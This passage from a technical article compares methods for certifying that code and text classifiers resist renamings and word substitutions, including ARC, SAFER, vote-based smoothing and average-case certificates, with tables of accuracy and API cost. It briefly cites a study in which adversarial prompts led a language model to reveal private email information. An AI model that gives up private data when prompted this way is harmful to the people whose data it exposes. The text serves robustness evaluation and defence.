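The same method should work for renaming. A function with seven identifiers and 1,000 candidate names has 7,001 versions with at most one renaming. At 1,000 programs per second, a developer could check every version of 1,000 such functions in about two hours. The resulting robust accuracy would be an upper bound on robust accuracy when more renamings are allowed.

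A stronger attack narrows the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by lowering the latter. The HotFlip test that Zhang and colleagues used tries only five variants per sentence. It's better to run several attacks and count an input as broken if any succeeds. The attacks must stay inside $S(x)$, and if the certificate covers a vote, they must target the vote rather than the base model.

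Comparing models by certified accuracy alone can be misleading. The table shows two comparisons from Zhang and colleagues on SST2. The last column is certified accuracy divided by exhaustive accuracy.

| Allowed changes | Model | Certified (%) | Exhaustive (%) | Share proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three synonyms | Convolutional, trained by Huang and colleagues | 44.5 | 76.5 | 58 |
| Three synonyms | LSTM trained with ARC | 73.3 | 77.9 | 94 |
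| Two duplicated words, two synonyms | LSTM trained with bounds for duplication only | 15.9 | 66.7 | 24 |
| Two duplicated words, two synonyms | LSTM trained with ARC | 55.4 | 64.0 | 87 |

In the first comparison, ARC leads by 28.8 points in certified accuracy but by only 1.4 points in actual robustness. In the second, the model with far fewer certificates is more robust. The certified figures in the last two rows predate Zhang's correction to ARC's code, but the correction does not affect the ranking by exhaustive accuracy.

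### ARC against POPQORN and SAFER

POPQORN is an earlier method that certifies LSTMs against changes of limited size to a word's embedding. It cannot use a list of synonyms, so Zhang and colleagues had it certify a ball around each word's embedding that reached the farthest synonym. They ran POPQORN and ARC on 100 SST2 sentences with up to three substitutions.

| Model | Certified by ARC | Certified by POPQORN | POPQORN crashed |
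|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ARC | 67 | 22 | 45 |
| Trained normally | 5 | 28 | 1 |

ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes, about 4,500 times as long. Which method certified more sentences depended on the training. The first row is hard to interpret because POPQORN crashed on 45 sentences and would have tied with ARC if it had certified them all. The second row is clearer, with POPQORN certifying more than five times as many sentences as ARC even though its ball covered more than the synonyms.

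A hundred sentences is a small sample. *Position* (2025), a paper about small evaluation sets, reports that with 100 test items the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For the normally trained model, the Wilson intervals are 2% to 11% for ARC and 20% to 37% for POPQORN, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

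SAFER, which certifies a vote over random synonym substitutions, had higher certified accuracy than ARC on IMDB film reviews. The comparison used a bidirectional LSTM and allowed up to two substitutions.

| Training | ARC (%) | SAFER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random variants | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| ARC's bounds | 79.6 | 86.7 |

Zhang and colleagues did not rank the two because SAFER's guarantee is statistical. But at SAFER's 1% error level, false certificates should add less than one point on average, much less than the 7.1-point gap in the second row. A developer who could also choose the training would compare 79.6% with 89.7%, a gap of 10.1 points.

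The stronger objection is that the certificates cover different things. ARC's applies to one network that makes one prediction per review, while SAFER's applies to a vote over thousands of predictions, which the developer has to run every time the classifier is used. SAFER also covers only substitutions, whereas ARC can handle deleted and duplicated words.

### What drives the cost

The table shows how much the computation for one certificate grows as the problem gets harder. The figures come from applying the complexity formulas of Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues to an LSTM. The row for checking every variant assumes 1,000 names and seven identifiers, or 14 in the longer program. The row for ARC assumes two kinds of change.

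| Method | Program twice as long | Limits raised from two to four | Layers twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every variant | 9 times | 1.7 million times | 4 times |
| Intervals | 2 times | No change | 4 times |
| Linear bounds | At least 2 times | No change | 8 times |
| ARC | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| Voting | 2 times | No change | 4 times |

Length matters more for a transformer, because doubling the length quadruples the number of token pairs that attention compares. The third column lists "no change" both for plain intervals, which don't depend on the limit, and for a vote, which needs a clearer majority when the limit is higher.

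A developer can therefore adjust the number of votes. Suppose a function has 40 names, of which five stay visible in each copy. A certificate against four renamings needs a lower bound on the vote share above 0.927. At a 0.1% error level, 100 votes must be unanimous to meet this requirement, while about 650 of 10,000 votes can differ from the majority.

A certificate only needs to establish that the vote share is above a threshold, so a very precise estimate of the share is rarely worthwhile. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, calculate that a target error of 0.5% at 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true share is one half, and 41,500 if it is 5%. Sampling can stop early when the vote is clear. But stopping as soon as an ordinary confidence bound looks good enough raises the error rate, because each extra check is another chance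 for random variation to push the bound past the threshold.

*CITE* (2026) presents a test that stays valid no matter when sampling stops. It certifies that the most frequent answer in a sample is the language model's most likely answer, which is a different claim from robustness. In one experiment on competition mathematics problems, with up to 256 samples, the test succeeded 83.3% of the time and needed 49 samples on average when it did. A simpler correction for checking the results repeatedly might suit a hidden-name vote, where the threshold is known in advance.

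Developers can also reuse votes after a small change to the model. Ugare and colleagues compressed image classifiers by storing the weights with fewer bits or removing the smallest ones. Their upper bound on how often the old and new models disagreed on noisy images averaged about 1%. If the old vote share was at least $\underline{p}$ and the disagreement is at most $\zeta$, the new share is at least $\underline{p} - \zeta$. Estimating the disagreement took fewer samples than certifying the new model from scratch and made certification up to 4.1 times faster.

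Nothing in that step is specific to images. For hidden names, the test for the compressed model would be

$$\underline{p} - \zeta - \Delta > \tfrac12,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the largest share of copies that the renamings can affect. The error probabilities of the two estimates add up.

### The price of 100 and of 10,000 calls

A small model produces votes quickly. Collecting 10,000 votes would take about 72 seconds at the speed Han and colleagues measured for defect detection with CodeBERT, not counting the time to make the copies. With a large commercial model, the developer pays for each call.

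The table is based on an assumed function of 500 tokens, 100 tokens of instructions and a ten-token answer. For the last column, the assumed output is 1,000 tokens in total, because the model reasons before it answers. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which also gives the price of the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

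| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 100 calls | 10,000 calls | 10,000 calls with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.52 | $52 | $448 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.13 | $13 | $112 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | Under $0.01 | $0.65 | $5.60 |

Certifying a test set of 1,000 functions on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $130 with 100 short calls per function and $13,000 with 10,000. The guarantee covers only the vote over repeated calls, so scanning other code with the same guarantee also takes repeated calls per function. Scanning a code base of 100,000 functions would cost $13,000 with 100 calls per function, compared with $130 with one.

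Discounts lower the cost somewhat. Anthropic charges half price for Claude Mythos 5.1 when a customer submits calls in batches. Discounts for repeated input save less because they apply only to the beginning that inputs share, and two copies of a program with different names hidden stop matching at the first name that only one of them shows.

Commercial models present other obstacles besides price. The developer may be unable to retrain the model, and the old certificates no longer apply if the provider replaces it.

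### Worst case and average case

Some recent work uses "certification" for a weaker claim. Instead of covering every member of $S(x)$, it draws changes at random from a distribution $D$ and shows that

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[F(z) = F(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

with a stated confidence. Suppose a developer tries 300 random renamings of the two parameters of `av_fft_init` and the prediction never changes. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the renamings are harmless. But there are about a million, so up to 10,000 could still change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one.

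Randomized smoothing starts with the same calculation. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the vote share describes the average over random copies. It becomes a worst-case guarantee only with the further argument that two programs in the set have most of their hidden copies in common.

Average-case certificates have become common for language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. A specification draws independent prompts, checks each response and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The researchers found, with 95% confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on one distribution of adversarial prompts.

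They argue that methods such as interval bounds are fundamentally unsuited to modern language models because they scale badly, lose precision and require access to the weights. They also consider some failures inevitable in such a large input space, and conclude that statistical certification is the strongest guarantee available. This argument is convincing for open-ended conversation but goes too far for classification, where a sound vote gives a worst-case guarantee without access to the weights.

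*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches. It computes deterministic bounds on a model's risk for each prompt, then samples 300 prompts to estimate how many are risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) instead bounds how far random changes to the input can shift the output of part of a network. This bound holds with some probability over those changes.

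Sampling is much less informative when failures are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on the chance of a harmful output, because the sample contains none. Its method steers generation towards harmful outputs and obtains a tighter bound that is still valid. Similarly, an attack on a code model finds failures that random renaming would miss.

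#### Averaging over inputs

The proxy certificate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* averages over inputs instead of changes, so the adversary may still choose the worst allowed change. It uses a few hundred unlabelled examples to set a threshold, then approves a prediction if the model's score on one random copy of the input exceeds that threshold. It guarantees that, over many future inputs, at most 5% both receive approval and have a prediction that the adversary has changed.

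On images, this reduced calls per input from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are used to choose the label. The text experiment used AG News and allowed inserted tokens.

| Insertions | Approved by the full certificate (%) | Approved by the proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. At five insertions the proxy approved only 4.5% of the articles, so the guarantee would hold even if every approval were wrong. A developer who relies on approvals needs a limit on the share of approvals that are wrong, and this method does not give one.

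### Certificates for code generators

A model that writes code has no fixed list of classes, and a renamed variable in its input may properly lead to different text in its output. One can replace the label with a test result. Let $G(z)$ be the program that the model generates from input $z$, which may vary from run to run. A worst-case certificate would then prove that

$$\Pr\big[G(z) \text{ passes the unit tests}\big] \ge q \quad \text{for every } z \in S(x).$$

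An average-case certificate would prove it only for a random $z$.

Published measurements provide neither. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested six models with 29 changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. All six did worse, and larger models were not reliably more robust. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes another measure, robust pass@k, which takes the worst result over a fixed number of randomly changed prompts and is therefore a form of attack accuracy with random search as the attack.

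#### Extending the hidden-name vote

The argument behind the hidden-name vote would extend to generators, although nobody seems to have tried it. Suppose a model translates C functions into Rust, and the developer shows it copies with all but one of seven names replaced by placeholders. Identical copies give the same chance of a passing translation. Renaming $r$ identifiers can therefore lower the pass rate by at most $\Delta$. If 95 of 100 copies lead to a passing translation, the lower bound on the pass rate is about 0.84 at a 0.1% error level. After any single renaming, it would still be at least

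$$0.84 - 0.14 = 0.70.$$

The tests must be able to call the translated function by the same name in every case, and the model must cope with placeholders.

Without unit tests, one could compare how the generated programs behave and accept the majority behaviour. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups programs that behave alike and returns an answer only if a large enough share agree. If the threshold is 80% and the true share is 60%, then by its formula the chance of wrongly accepting a program with 100 samples is at most about 0.01%. But this shows only that the model's programs are consistent for one prompt. They would also have to agree on hidden copies for the result to be evidence about renaming.

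#### What the tests can distinguish

A certificate on test results covers only the behavior that the tests check. *GenOS* gives an example with six sorting functions run on 121 short lists. Tests that compare only return values can't distinguish a function that sorts the original list from one that returns a sorted copy. Also checking the original list after each run reveals the difference.

*GenOS* also gives the number of samples needed to compare two prompts directly. To estimate the difference between their pass rates to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, its formula requires about 4,060 generated programs per prompt. If each program has 500 tokens and the input length is the same as before, this costs about $50 on GPT-6.2 Sol. The $50 covers one pair of prompts, while a set of renamings can contain millions.

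The certificate matters less if the tests can run every time the model is used, because the developer can reject any program that fails. *GenOS* proves that when the check is sound, every accepted program is correct, however unreliable the generator is. A robustness certificate then gives a lower bound on how often the generator succeeds. With a pass rate of at least 0.70, five independent attempts would all fail at most 0.24% of the time. Unit tests are usually not sound, because a wrong program can pass them.

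### What to report

The table shows what a report of a certificate must state, using invented figures for a defect detector tested on 1,000 functions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Consistent renaming of parameters and local variables to any legal name not already in use |
| Unit | Identifiers renamed; 41% certified for one, 23% for two |
| Confidence | 99.9% for each function, from 10,000 votes |
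| Clean accuracy | 61% for the vote, 62% for the base model, 54% for always answering "free of defects" |
| Abstentions | 3%, counted as failures |
| Attack check | No success on the 410 functions certified for one renaming, with 1,000 new names tried for each identifier |

The report should give the share of programs certified at each radius instead of an average radius, and make clear that a radius of two means the test passed at two. The confidence entry has to specify whether the error rate holds for each program or only on average.

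The attack check should target the finished classifier on certified inputs and stay within the certified radius. It should include changes that are hard for the method to handle, such as very long names or insertions in the middle of a file. If the method is deterministic, one successful attack proves that there is an error in the theorem or the code.

With a vote, a successful attack may only mean that the sampled vote was close, so the developer should repeat the vote with more copies. If the attack still succeeds, the certificate is false. At a 0.1% error level, one false certificate among 1,000 functions could be due to chance, but four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

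Passing the check doesn't show that the proof is valid, as the case of LipsLev illustrates.
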